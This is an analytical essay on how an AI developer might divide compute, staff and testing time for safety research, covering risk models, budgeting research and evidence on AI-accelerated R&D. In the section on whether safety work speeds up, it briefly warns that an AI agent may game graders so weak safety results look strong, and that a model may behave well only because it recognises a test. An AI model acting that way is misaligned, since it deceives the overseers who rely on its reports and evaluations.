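If H is the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

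With a 5% safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month and reaches 1.55 after 18 months, when the danger is 21% of what it would be with no safety knowledge. With a share of just under 15%, S grows about 36% faster and reaches 2.11 in the same time, and the danger is 12% of what it would be with no safety knowledge.

The regulator wants the lowest possible probability of catastrophe. It can take compute from customers, but only if they lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. It also can't let any stage of progress slip by more than 12 months, which represents the time a rival needs to catch up.

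Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them. Customers therefore keep 88.5% of the value of their services with 0.885², or about 78%, of their compute. Their share of total compute falls from 45% to 35.2%. The difference goes to safety research, whose share rises from 5% to 14.8%, while capability research stays at 50%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

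Nothing in this calculation singles out 14.8% as the right safety share. It is the most that customers can pay for within the assumed limit, and a different limit gives a different share:

| Services customers may lose | Customers' share | Safety share | Catastrophe probability, constant share | Catastrophe probability, most spent early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
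| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

The other inputs are assumptions too. The 75% risk comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" along with an estimate that strict regulation could cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of the period, and infers from it how productive safety research must be. The estimate of what safety compute achieves therefore depends on an illustrative figure and on an interpretation that the AI Futures Project did not give it. A 14.8% share would leave the risk at 62.9% if the pause cut it only to 50%, and at 51.7% if the pause cut it to 30%.

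If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same share reduces it to 16.3%, or to 13.8% if most of the safety compute is used early. The chosen share stays the same because the limit on lost services determines it. The model is better suited to comparing ways to use a given sacrifice than to deciding how large the sacrifice should be.

A company would also weigh the loss of compute differently. The developer in Gan's model has no interests of its own, and services are an index that isn't directly tied to revenue. A real developer loses sales when customers get less compute, and may lose its lead when capability research gets less.

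### Who gives up the compute

A point of compute supports the same amount of safety research whether it comes from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, while each point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the company to the danger at each level for longer. On balance, Gan finds that a point taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than a point taken from customers.

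Taking compute from capability research can also deprive customers of more services than taking it from them directly, because they have to wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it ends. If all of that compute can then go to customers, they lose a lot by waiting. Per unit of lost services, taking compute from customers reduces danger (measured in H) by 0.084 and taking it from capability research reduces it by 0.062, so the compute should come from customers. If customers could not use any of the released compute, the second figure would be 0.111 and the compute should come from capability research. The two options are equally good when customers get 63.5% of all compute at the end of the period.

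This result is fragile. In Gan's calculations, capability research becomes the better source of compute for safety when it uses more than 64% of all compute, or when its pace responds only weakly to compute, regardless of how much of the released compute customers can use. It also becomes the better source when the limit on lost services is high, because customers who have already lost half their compute will miss the next unit more. Under full redeployment, where customers can use all the released compute, this happens at a limit of about 30% of services.

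Anthropic's accounts suggest that it is above the 64% line. At most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers, which leaves at least 73% for research, internal use and free users. From these figures, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. Anthropic also says that demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply, so its customers already get less than they want. However, the 73% includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capability research alone could be below 64%. In 2025 the corresponding minimum was 62%, just below the line.

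A developer like Anthropic should look first to capability research when it needs more compute for safety. The model's numbers are shaky, but the reasoning for this is simple. When capability research already takes most of the compute, losing one more percentage point slows it only slightly, whereas the smaller share that serves customers has less to spare.

### Spending early or late

The last column of the table above shows the gain from using most of the safety compute early. The best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, cuts the share at every stage, and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. A simpler plan does nearly as well. It puts 25.8% into safety for the first three-tenths of the way and 5% after that. With it, the probability of catastrophe is 52.1%. Neither plan takes more from customers than the constant 14.8% share does,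 and neither delays any capability.

Safety spending is more effective early because knowledge gained in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, and because a given share of compute is worth less to customers at the start, when there are fewer chips and the models are weaker. Discounting future services favors later safety spending, but the effect is small at 3% a year. While both shares are free to move, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10% a month.

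Spending late becomes better if the productivity of safety research grows fast enough. Gan's condition is that its monthly growth must exceed 5.5% plus the fraction of the remaining danger that arises that month plus half the monthly growth in model quality. Productivity has to rise more than 3.16-fold over the period for this to happen at any point, and even that may not be enough.

The baseline assumes that AI speeds up capability research tenfold by the end of the period but makes safety research no more productive. That is hard to believe if AI can do safety research too. A tenfold rise in safety productivity would meet the 3.16-fold minimum, though it would not guarantee that spending late is better. A company that expects its future models to be much better at safety research therefore has a reason to save some compute for later.

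The baseline also favours early spending because it assumes that all danger ends with the period and that safety knowledge gained on weak models works just as well on strong ones. If some danger remains afterwards, the case for early spending weakens but does not reverse as long as productivity stays flat. If knowledge loses value as models get stronger, later work gains an advantage because it has less time to go out of date. Interpretability gives some reason to worry about this, because researchers in the field have questioned a basic assumption behind much of their earlier work.

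The AI Futures Project seems to recommend the opposite timing, though its argument is about when to slow capability research. It criticises constant limits on research compute because most of the time they gain comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety work. felipecalerof makes a similar complaint about pauses. A company can save its delays for later and still put compute into safety early, so the two views conflict only over how much better at safety research AI will become.

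In next year's budget, early spending is easiest to justify on work that will still apply to later models, such as building test environments and training staff, and hardest to justify on studying the quirks of a model that the company will replace in four months.

### Committing before anyone knows what works

A company usually has to choose its safety share before it knows how useful the compute will be. If it can't agree on probabilities, it can use minimax regret, a decision rule that Gan traces to work by Savage (1951) and Manski (2004). For each possible situation, the company works out each option's regret, which is how much worse that option does than the best one in that situation. The company then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

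Suppose leadership is choosing between safety shares of 5%, 15% and 30%. A little compute might be enough, more compute might keep helping, or compute might not help because the problem needs ideas. Leadership gives each combination of share and outcome a loss in points, which includes the remaining danger and the value of what the company gave up. The table shows the losses, with regrets in brackets.

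| Safety share | A little is enough | More keeps paying off | Compute does not help | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 (0) | 40 (22) | 30 (0) | 22 |
| 15% | 14 (4) | 24 (6) | 35 (5) | 6 |
| 30% | 22 (12) | 18 (0) | 44 (14) | 14 |

If more compute keeps helping, for example, the best choice is 30%, with a loss of 18. A company that chose 5% would lose 40, so its regret would be 22. The 15% share is never the best choice, but its largest regret is only 6, so the rule selects it.

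Changing one entry can change which share the rule selects. Suppose large experiments work only above a certain size, and a 15% share is too small for them. Its loss in the case where more compute keeps helping might then be 34 instead of 24. Its regret in that case would be 16, so the rule would select 30%, whose largest regret is still 14.

The list of options also affects which share is chosen. Suppose someone adds a 50% share with losses of 30, 4 and 60. Its largest regret is 30, so it would not be chosen. But the lowest possible loss when more compute keeps helping falls from 18 to 4, which raises the largest regret of the 15% share to 20. The 30% share, whose largest regret is still 14, becomes the choice. Anyone who wants a bigger safety budget could get one by adding an extreme option that nobody intends to pick, so leadership should settle the options before anyone fills in the losses.

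The rule also ignores probabilities, even when the company has some idea of them. If leadership thought there was a 60% chance that compute would not help and a 20% chance of each of the other situations, the average losses for the original options would be 28, 28.6 and 34.4, making 5% the best option by a small margin. Minimax regret makes more sense when people can't agree on such probabilities.

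Gan applies the rule on a larger scale, to 11,804 ways of dividing the compute and 13 versions of how safety research might work. In some versions, safety research is a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline. In others, its results partly stop applying to stronger models, or the danger continues after the period ends. Each division has to stay within the limit on lost services in every version.

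When the limit is 11.5% and customers can use all the released compute, the rule selects 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, this is the best constant division on the list that stays within the limit, so the company loses nothing by committing early. In the other three, each unit of safety compute also speeds up capability research as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute would. Better models then arrive sooner and make up for some of the services that customers lose, so the company could have chosen a larger safety share and stayed within the limit. Because the company doesn't know this in advance, the probability of catastrophe is up to 5.9 percentage points higher than it could have been.

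So before committing, a company would gain more from learning how much its safety work helps capability than from learning how productive that work is. This holds only when the limit on lost services is already fixed. In that case, if safety work doesn't help capability, the best plan is to use the full limit whether or not safety research is productive.

The benefit of the chosen division depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In the baseline, the division lowers the probability of catastrophe by 17 percentage points. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the same division lowers it by about one point, from 97.9% to 96.8%. A developer still deciding how much compute to take from its customers or its capability research would want to know which case is closer to the truth, and early results from its own safety work are probably the only way to find out.

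## Dividing the budget between compute, staff and time

A developer has to set a safety team's compute, staff and time together. As Tadepalli points out, people need compute to test their ideas, and compute is of little use without people to decide what to run on it. Even a team with plenty of both needs enough time before each release to finish its tests and act on what it finds.

Research leaves some chips idle even when a company has enough staff. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the training runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. Most of the rest went to experiments and other preparatory work, which uses chips less fully because they wait between runs, jobs fail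 and people stop to debug. A safety team mostly runs experiments, so it should expect to lose chip time in the same ways, and to lose more if it has too few people to prepare the next run.

### A formula for labour and compute

Much of the recent debate about the pace of AI research uses one simple formula:

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Compute, labour and the pace of research are all expressed as multiples of a starting level. Doubling compute alone multiplies the pace of research by 1.37 (2^0.45), doubling labour alone multiplies it by 1.46 (2^0.55), and doubling both doubles it.

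The formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt's appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's models. The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement rather than measurements. Greenblatt also finds exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse.

If a team could divide its money freely between labour and compute, the formula would have it spend 55% on labour and 45% on compute. Moderate departures from that split slow research only modestly. A team that spends 80% on labour still reaches 85% of the best possible pace, and one that spends 70% on compute reaches 87%. At 90% on labour, the figure falls to 67%. The 55/45 split also works fairly well if the formula's exponents are wrong. If the right ones were 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, the split would reach 95% of the best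 pace, and if they were reversed, it would reach 88%. Avoiding a lopsided budget therefore matters more than finding the exact division.

However, doubling "labour" in this formula means that every employee gets two hours of work done in one. Hiring twice as many people achieves less, because they have to coordinate and some of the work has to happen in sequence. Cotra (2026) similarly says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a team of ten does not get ten times as much valuable work done as one person. So 1.46 is better read as an upper limit on the effect of doubling headcount.

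The formula describes research that makes models more capable, and there does not seem to be an equivalent estimate for safety research. The right exponents probably differ a lot between areas of safety research. Theoretical work on deception may need almost no compute, while studying the neurons of a very large model needs a great deal.

### When one input can't replace the other

The formula assumes that a team can make up for a shortage of compute with more labour, and vice versa. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 when neither can replace the other, 1 in Greenblatt's formula, and above 1 when they replace each other easily. The table changes only the elasticity and keeps the weights at 0.45 and 0.55.

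| Elasticity | Pace with twice the compute | Pace with twice the labour | Pace with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 3.55 |
| 2.58 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 5.07 |

If labour doubles, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is close to zero. It matters much more if labour grows tenfold, as it might with AI agents. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would make research only 2.2 times as fast.

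The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity produced both the highest and the lowest value in the table. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more compute per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58. But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models to be useful. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, each experiment had become more expensive relative to salaries, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

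Both estimates depend on rough data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the first estimate, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make either one wrong. For comparison, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a passage in which Epoch AI cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing.

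A safety team may be able to tell from the kind of experiments it runs whether staff can substitute for compute. If it can learn what it needs from small models, careful experiment design can replace a lot of compute. If it has to test the company's largest model, it needs people and chips in fairly fixed proportions, and each experiment takes more compute as the models grow. If the next model takes three times as much compute to run, the same chips will support only a third as many experiments.

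### What AI agents do to the split

AI agents do the work of staff but run on compute, so the two budgets are becoming harder to separate. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that in mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

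At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A safety team of eight would need $4.8 million a year to match that. OpenAI itself pays less than list price, but the chips are still unavailable for anything else. If the agents' compute comes out of the team's allocation for experiments, every gain in labour from agents means fewer experiments. It makes sense to give agents their own budget line and to check that safety researchers can use them as freely as capability researchers do.

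Agents are also quickly becoming more useful. OpenAI estimated that in October they completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In OpenAI's September figures, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Running more agents therefore takes more staff attention, and a team can have more agents than it can supervise.

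Gains in coding output lead to smaller gains in research. Anthropic stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, used this figure to estimate that each researcher produces about 2.8 times as much (the square root of 8), if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster. By Greenblatt's formula, with no extra compute, that multiplies the pace of research by 1.77. Kwa's estimate for each researcher drops to about 2 if AI systems write nearly twice as many lines as people would for the same purpose, which is plausible.

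### The dispute over Anthropic's speed-up

The most detailed outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

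Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

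*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more chips. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as fast and the company also increases research compute by a factor of K. The pace then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and 55% of the speedup is attributable to labour. Splitting METR's 80% the same way gives 44% to AI and 36% to the added compute.

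The assumption that Anthropic could add so much compute is weak. Chips get harder to find as a company diverts more of them from customers and training runs, and if it added fewer, AI would account for more of its speed-up. The figures in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, imply that the cost of an extra unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute for AI to account for 80% of the speed-up.

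Both explanations could be wrong. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and before agents were much use for research. Anthropic's doubling came a year or so later and may simply be the result of the same change in training methods.

This disagreement matters for safety teams. If agents alone produced the speed-up, safety researchers could more or less keep up with capability teams by using the same agents, but if much of it came from added compute, they would fall behind unless they also got more chips. By Greenblatt's formula, when agents make people four times as fast, a capability team whose compute also quadruples speeds up fourfold, while a safety team with the same agents and its old compute speeds up only 2.1 times.

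### Whether safety work speeds up as much

No leading developer seems to have published separate automation figures for safety research. OpenAI expects an automated researcher to be able to work on safety too, but warns against assuming that safety will keep pace with capabilities.

There are reasons to expect a gap. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Safety work includes many of these, such as running a standard set of tests or watching a training run for odd behaviour, and agents are probably about as good at them as at the equivalent capability work. But a safety team also has to decide, without an answer key, whether a model behaves well because it is safe or because it has recognised the test. An agent that is good at producing whatever a grader will mark highly, as Mowshowitz described GPT-6.2 Astra, could make a weak safety result look strong, so a person has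 to check its work.

Even a modest difference in how much work agents can take over has a large effect on how long a project takes. Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people. If they can take over 85 days of work in a 100-day capability project, the project takes 23.5 days. If they can take over only 60 days of work in a 100-day safety project, it takes 46 days. The capability team is then 4.3 times as fast as before, and the safety team 2.2 times as fast.

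In that situation, the safety team's scarce resource is experienced people's judgement, and buying more agents would do little to reduce the remaining 40 days. A developer could measure the gap by breaking down its agents' success rates into safety and capability tasks, much as OpenAI already breaks them down by kind of work.

### Time to hire

A company can reassign chips in a day, but hiring a researcher takes months. Suppose leadership doubles an eight-person safety team's compute and number of posts on 1 January. If recruitment takes four months and the new hires need another three months to reach full speed, the team will have twice the compute but only eight people working at full speed until August.

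Under Greenblatt's formula, the team works 1.37 times as fast during those seven months. If the eight people spend a tenth of their time on interviews and training, it works only 1.29 times as fast. The gain is even smaller if people and compute are poor substitutes for each other, and leadership may then conclude in June that the team didn't need the compute.

Actual hiring lags will differ between companies, which publish little about their safety staff. Whatever the lag, leadership can approve the posts first and schedule the compute to arrive with the new hires, or let existing staff use the early compute for agents and for large experiments that need little supervision. Hiring lags also limit how much safety work a company can usefully move to the start of a period.

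### Time to test

Safety testing is easily cut short because it comes last. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process.

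Both reports relied on unnamed sources, concern a single company, and are old by the standards of this industry. OpenAI's reply about automation is fair for standard tests, which a computer can run overnight, but less convincing for problems that nobody has thought to test for. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

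Faster progress leaves less time for testing between releases. If a company releases a model every 24 weeks, six weeks of testing take up a quarter of the interval. If progress doubles in speed and the company still releases a model after each similar gain, the interval shrinks to 12 weeks and the same tests take up half of it. Moving some tests into the training period helps, and OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

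Waiting may also leave less compute unused than leadership fears. Between 20 July and 6 August, a period that included the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face breach, most of OpenAI's Astra-class experiments tested new safety and security measures. On 7 August, early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to tighter restrictions. Over the following week, the compute going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed compute went to other models, so few chips sat idle. Delaying one model therefore doesn't stop capability research, which mostly moves to other models.

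Some industry leaders want the law to guarantee time for safety work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a set of rules for leading developers, one of which would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

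The wait would delay a company's research by less than its full length, because research can continue with the older model. Suppose the new model would make researchers twice as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then progress 1.46 times as fast, so work that takes 60 days with the older model would take 41. A 60-day wait would therefore set the company back by 19 days, and a 90-day wait by about four weeks. The setback would be longer if the new model were a bigger improvement.

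Whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on the work that must be done. METR's study at Anthropic took 78 days, so a similar one would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. That study looked at the pace of research across a whole company, and testing one model might take less time. Either way, the testers and their compute have to be ready on the first day, because queuing three weeks for chips would leave 39 days of a 60-day wait.

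## Who should set the budget: leadership, safety teams or both

Who draws up the budget partly determines whether testers have chips on the first day. Leadership knows how much compute the company will have, which models it plans to release, what its competitors seem to be doing and how much customers will pay. The safety team knows which experiments are worth running, what each one costs and which of last year's projects are making no progress. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a negotiation knows things about costs or prospects that the other does not.

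In a top-down budget, leadership sets the amounts. In a participative budget, the team proposes or negotiates its own budget. Accountants also call this bottom-up budgeting when the process starts with the team's proposal.

### The case for each

The best argument for top-down budgeting is that all teams draw on the same pool of chips. If six teams each ask for a quarter of the company's compute, their requests add up to 150% of it, and only leadership can see all six and decide which to cut. Leadership can also set a safety share before the safety team has enough projects to fill it, which helps when researchers have stopped planning experiments because they didn't expect to be able to run them. If the share turns out too small, leadership is clearly responsible. Top-down budgeting also takes less of researchers' time than negotiation, since those who spend two weeks a year on budget proposals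 lose about 4% of their working time.

One argument for involving safety teams is that they know things about their projects that leadership may not. Someone who has never run the experiments is unlikely to know that a project needs 60 units of compute at once and would get nothing from 5 units a month, or that it will stall until the team hires an engineer. *Enseignements d'une meta-analyse sur le lien participation budgétaire* (Bonache, Maurice and colleagues, 2009), a French review of the research, reports that people who help to set a budget tend to feel more committed to it. Safety research also broadly fits the conditions in which, according to earlier work cited in the review, companies use participation: they need to plan in an uncertain environment, motivate people whose tasks are uncertain, and coordinate tasks that depend on one another.

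### What the team's knowledge is worth

*The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) describes Antle and Eppen's 1985 model, a standard model of the problem. A superior and a subordinate both know what a project will earn and how likely each possible cost is, but only the subordinate learns the actual cost. The subordinate then requests a budget, and the superior accepts or rejects it. If the superior accepts, the subordinate keeps any money the project doesn't use. A subordinate who cares only about money will always ask for the most the superior would accept, so the request reveals nothing about the cost.

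Real teams are usually more honest than that, and whether leadership should ask them what a project costs depends on how much more honest they are. Suppose a safety project is worth 100 units of compute to leadership, and its cost is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80. If leadership knew the cost, it would allocate exactly that much and gain 50 units on average. With a top-down budget, it must choose one amount for all four cases. If it chooses 60, the team can do the project in three of the four cases, and leadership gains 40 each time because it gives up the full 60 even when the project needs less. When the project costs 80, the team returns the 60 units, so the average gain is 30. No other fixed amount does better.

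Suppose leadership asks the team instead, and the team pads its request by a fraction of the difference between the true cost and 100. If that fraction is a quarter, the team asks for 40 units when the project costs 20. The table shows how much leadership gains on average, first for this project and then for one whose cost is equally likely to be 44, 48, 52 or 56.

| How leadership sets the amount | Cost between 20 and 80 | Cost between 44 and 56 |
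|---|---|---|
| It knows the cost | 50 | 50 |
| It chooses the best fixed amount | 30 | 44 |
| It asks, and the team pads by a tenth | 45 | 45 |
| It asks, and the team pads by a quarter | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| It asks, and the team pads by half | 25 | 25 |

For the project whose compute needs vary widely, asking the team is better as long as it pads by less than 40%. For the other, leadership already knows the compute needed to within a few units, so asking is better only if the team pads by less than 12%. The example treats unused compute as wasted, but a safety team would probably run other experiments with it, so the company loses less under both methods than the table suggests.

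*A Theory of Participative Budgeting* (Heinle, Ross and Saouma, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. It finds that conflicts of interest cause smaller losses under top-down budgeting than under bottom-up budgeting when information asymmetry is fairly low. By that reasoning, leadership could set the budget for standard tests and monitoring without consulting the safety team, since it can roughly estimate their cost from past bills, but should ask the team about new research.

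In their model, one side has private information under either process, and the choice of process determines which side. Top-down budgeting stops a safety team from overstating its costs, but leadership can still tell the team that there are no chips to spare, and the team has no way to check. Heinle and colleagues also find that the superior always prefers either the minimum or the maximum amount of private information, while the manager prefers a middling amount or the maximum. So even a well-meaning safety team may not want leadership to know everything about its costs.

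### Whether participation improves performance

A company might accept some padding in its teams' budgets if helping to set those budgets made the teams work better. Accounting researchers have studied for decades whether it does, mostly by asking managers how much say they have in their budgets and how well they do their jobs.

Derfuss's (2016) meta-analysis, *Reconsidering the participative budgeting–performance relation*, found a positive and statistically significant link overall between participative budgeting and performance. The link held across settings for the performance of managers and departments, and for performance against budget. For managers, it also depended on how researchers measured performance, including whether the measures were objective or subjective. For whole organisations, the results varied too much to support a general conclusion. Organisation-level performance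 matters most to an AI developer, because a safety team can carry out its plans very well without making the company's models much safer.

The French reviews are less reassuring. In their 2009 review, Bonache and colleagues found a clear positive link across all usable studies, but not when they kept only those with random samples. They could use 10 of the 11 such studies. Bonache, Maurice and Moris repeated the exercise with more studies in *Participation budgétaire et performance managériale* (2010) and found the opposite pattern. The table gives the combined effects with and without extra weight for studies the reviewers rated more highly.

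| Studies included | Effect, weighted by quality | Effect, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, all usable studies | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 2009, random samples only | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2010, all 58 usable studies | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 2010, 20 studies with random samples | 1.18 | 1.22 |

In 2009, the better studies showed almost no effect, but in 2010 they showed a much stronger effect than the other studies did. The 2009 result was also less negative than it sounds, because the reviewers used a strict 1% significance threshold. The unweighted effect of 0.14 would have passed the more usual 5% test.

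These numbers are hard to interpret in practical terms. The 2009 review calculated each study's effect by dividing the estimate by its own standard deviation, so a large study could get a high score for a small benefit. The 2010 review presents its two figures for all usable studies as performance gains of 12% and 21%, but questionnaire ratings can't support such precise claims. About a third of the 207 separate results the 2010 review counted were negative.

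The same group reached yet another conclusion in *Budgetary participation and managerial performance*, which combines three meta-analyses and finds that participation has no significant effect overall. *A best evidence synthesis* suggests that the result depends on the country. It found a positive link in American and Taiwanese surveys and a negative but non-significant one in Australian surveys.

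Even a stable positive link would not show that participation improves performance. Random sampling makes the managers in a survey more representative, but nobody randomly assigned how much say they have. Companies may consult their best managers more. They may also choose participative budgets where managers know a lot that leadership doesn't, so a comparison between companies would partly reflect that difference in circumstances.

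New studies continue to link participation in budgeting to better performance without settling why. Guterres and Lavarda (2026) surveyed businesses in Timor-Leste and found that participation was associated with both better performance and more information sharing. Information sharing is one of the main reasons to expect participation to help, but they found no evidence that it explained the better performance. Bonache and colleagues suggested in 2009 that a company could run its own experiment by letting only some managers participate. A developer with a dozen safety teams could try this for a year, though with so few teams it could detect only a large effect.

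### Who has the last word

Participation can mean anything from being consulted to making the final decision. *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals* (Rankin, Schwartz and Young, 2008) tested whether this difference affects honesty. The experiment varied whether the subordinate or the superior had final authority over the budget. It also required some subordinates to state what their project would cost, so that padding the budget meant lying, while others only proposed how to divide the project's earnings.

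Subordinates who had to state the cost padded their budgets less when they had final authority, but not when their superior did. Rankin and colleagues suggest, with some support from their data, that people treat a budget someone else can reject as a negotiation, in which each side looks after itself. Asking for a factual statement of cost may therefore do little good if the team thinks it is haggling. The result doesn't show that teams with final authority pad less overall.

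Douthit and Stevens then ran two experiments in which the superior could reject the budget, and found that honesty has more effect than this suggests. When subordinates didn't know how much the superior earned relative to them, having to state the cost greatly reduced padding. When they did know, the effect was only marginally significant. In the second experiment the superior also set the subordinate's salary, and honesty still had a strong effect. Higher salaries also reduced padding, but the savings were smaller than the extra salary.

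Douthit and Stevens expect most workplaces to resemble the more favourable condition, because subordinates rarely know exactly what their superiors gain. A leading AI developer may be an exception. Its safety researchers can see the product launches and may own shares, so they have a good idea who benefits when compute goes to capability research. They may therefore be more likely than other employees to treat the budget as a negotiation over who gets what.

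Most safety teams won't have final authority over their total budget, and their input may or may not change it. Byrne and Damon (2008) argue in *To participate or not to participate?* that studies of giving managers a voice conflict largely because they measure different things. The effect of a voice depends on whether it influences the final allocation and whether the manager sees the result as unfair, unfavourable or unattainable. Suppose a team asks for 60 units and gets 40. If leadership explains that a competitor's release has forced cuts everywhere, the team may accept the cut as unfavourable but fair. But if its main experiment needs at least 50, the budget is unattainable however well leadership explains it.

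Asking a safety team for budget proposals and then ignoring them may be worse than not asking. Bonache and colleagues note that in many companies this pseudo-participation is more common than real participation. *Participative Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Honesty of Communication* (Krishnan, Marinich and Shields, 2013) describes participation as a promise that subordinates expect their superiors to keep, and reports that subordinates feel violated when it is broken. If leadership has already decided on the total, it is better off saying so and asking the team only how to use it.

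### How far the evidence carries over

A search of 19 leading accounting journals found 59 empirical studies of budgeting in private companies published between 2003 and 2023. Twenty were experiments, many with students, and 22 were surveys. Participation in budgeting was the most common subject, with 13 studies, including six student experiments and six surveys.

The experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers decide who faces which rules. But in settings like Antle and Eppen's, the two sides deal with each other once and the superior never finds out the true cost, whereas a safety team and its leadership negotiate every year and remember what happened. The surveys cover working managers, but the samples are small (the median in the 2009 French review was 81 people) and managers often rate themselves. Perhaps the closest sample to a research staff in the 2010 review is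 a group of 358 Japanese engineers, among whom participation was positively linked to performance, but this is thin support for a decision about billions of dollars' worth of chips.

An AI developer also differs from the companies in these studies in a way that could change the conclusions. In the standard model, both sides know what the project is worth and disagree only about its cost. But nobody knows what a new test for deception is worth before it exists, and they may not know afterward either. So the team's private knowledge covers the value of the work as well as its cost. This strengthens the case for asking the team, but it also gives the team more room to exaggerate, and leadership may never find out.

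The safety team may also disagree with the company's plans. In the accounting models, managers want more money or an easier job. A safety researcher may instead sincerely believe that the company should delay its next model and spend three times as much on testing. That request could be honest and still be far more than leadership would approve. Better cost reports won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept.

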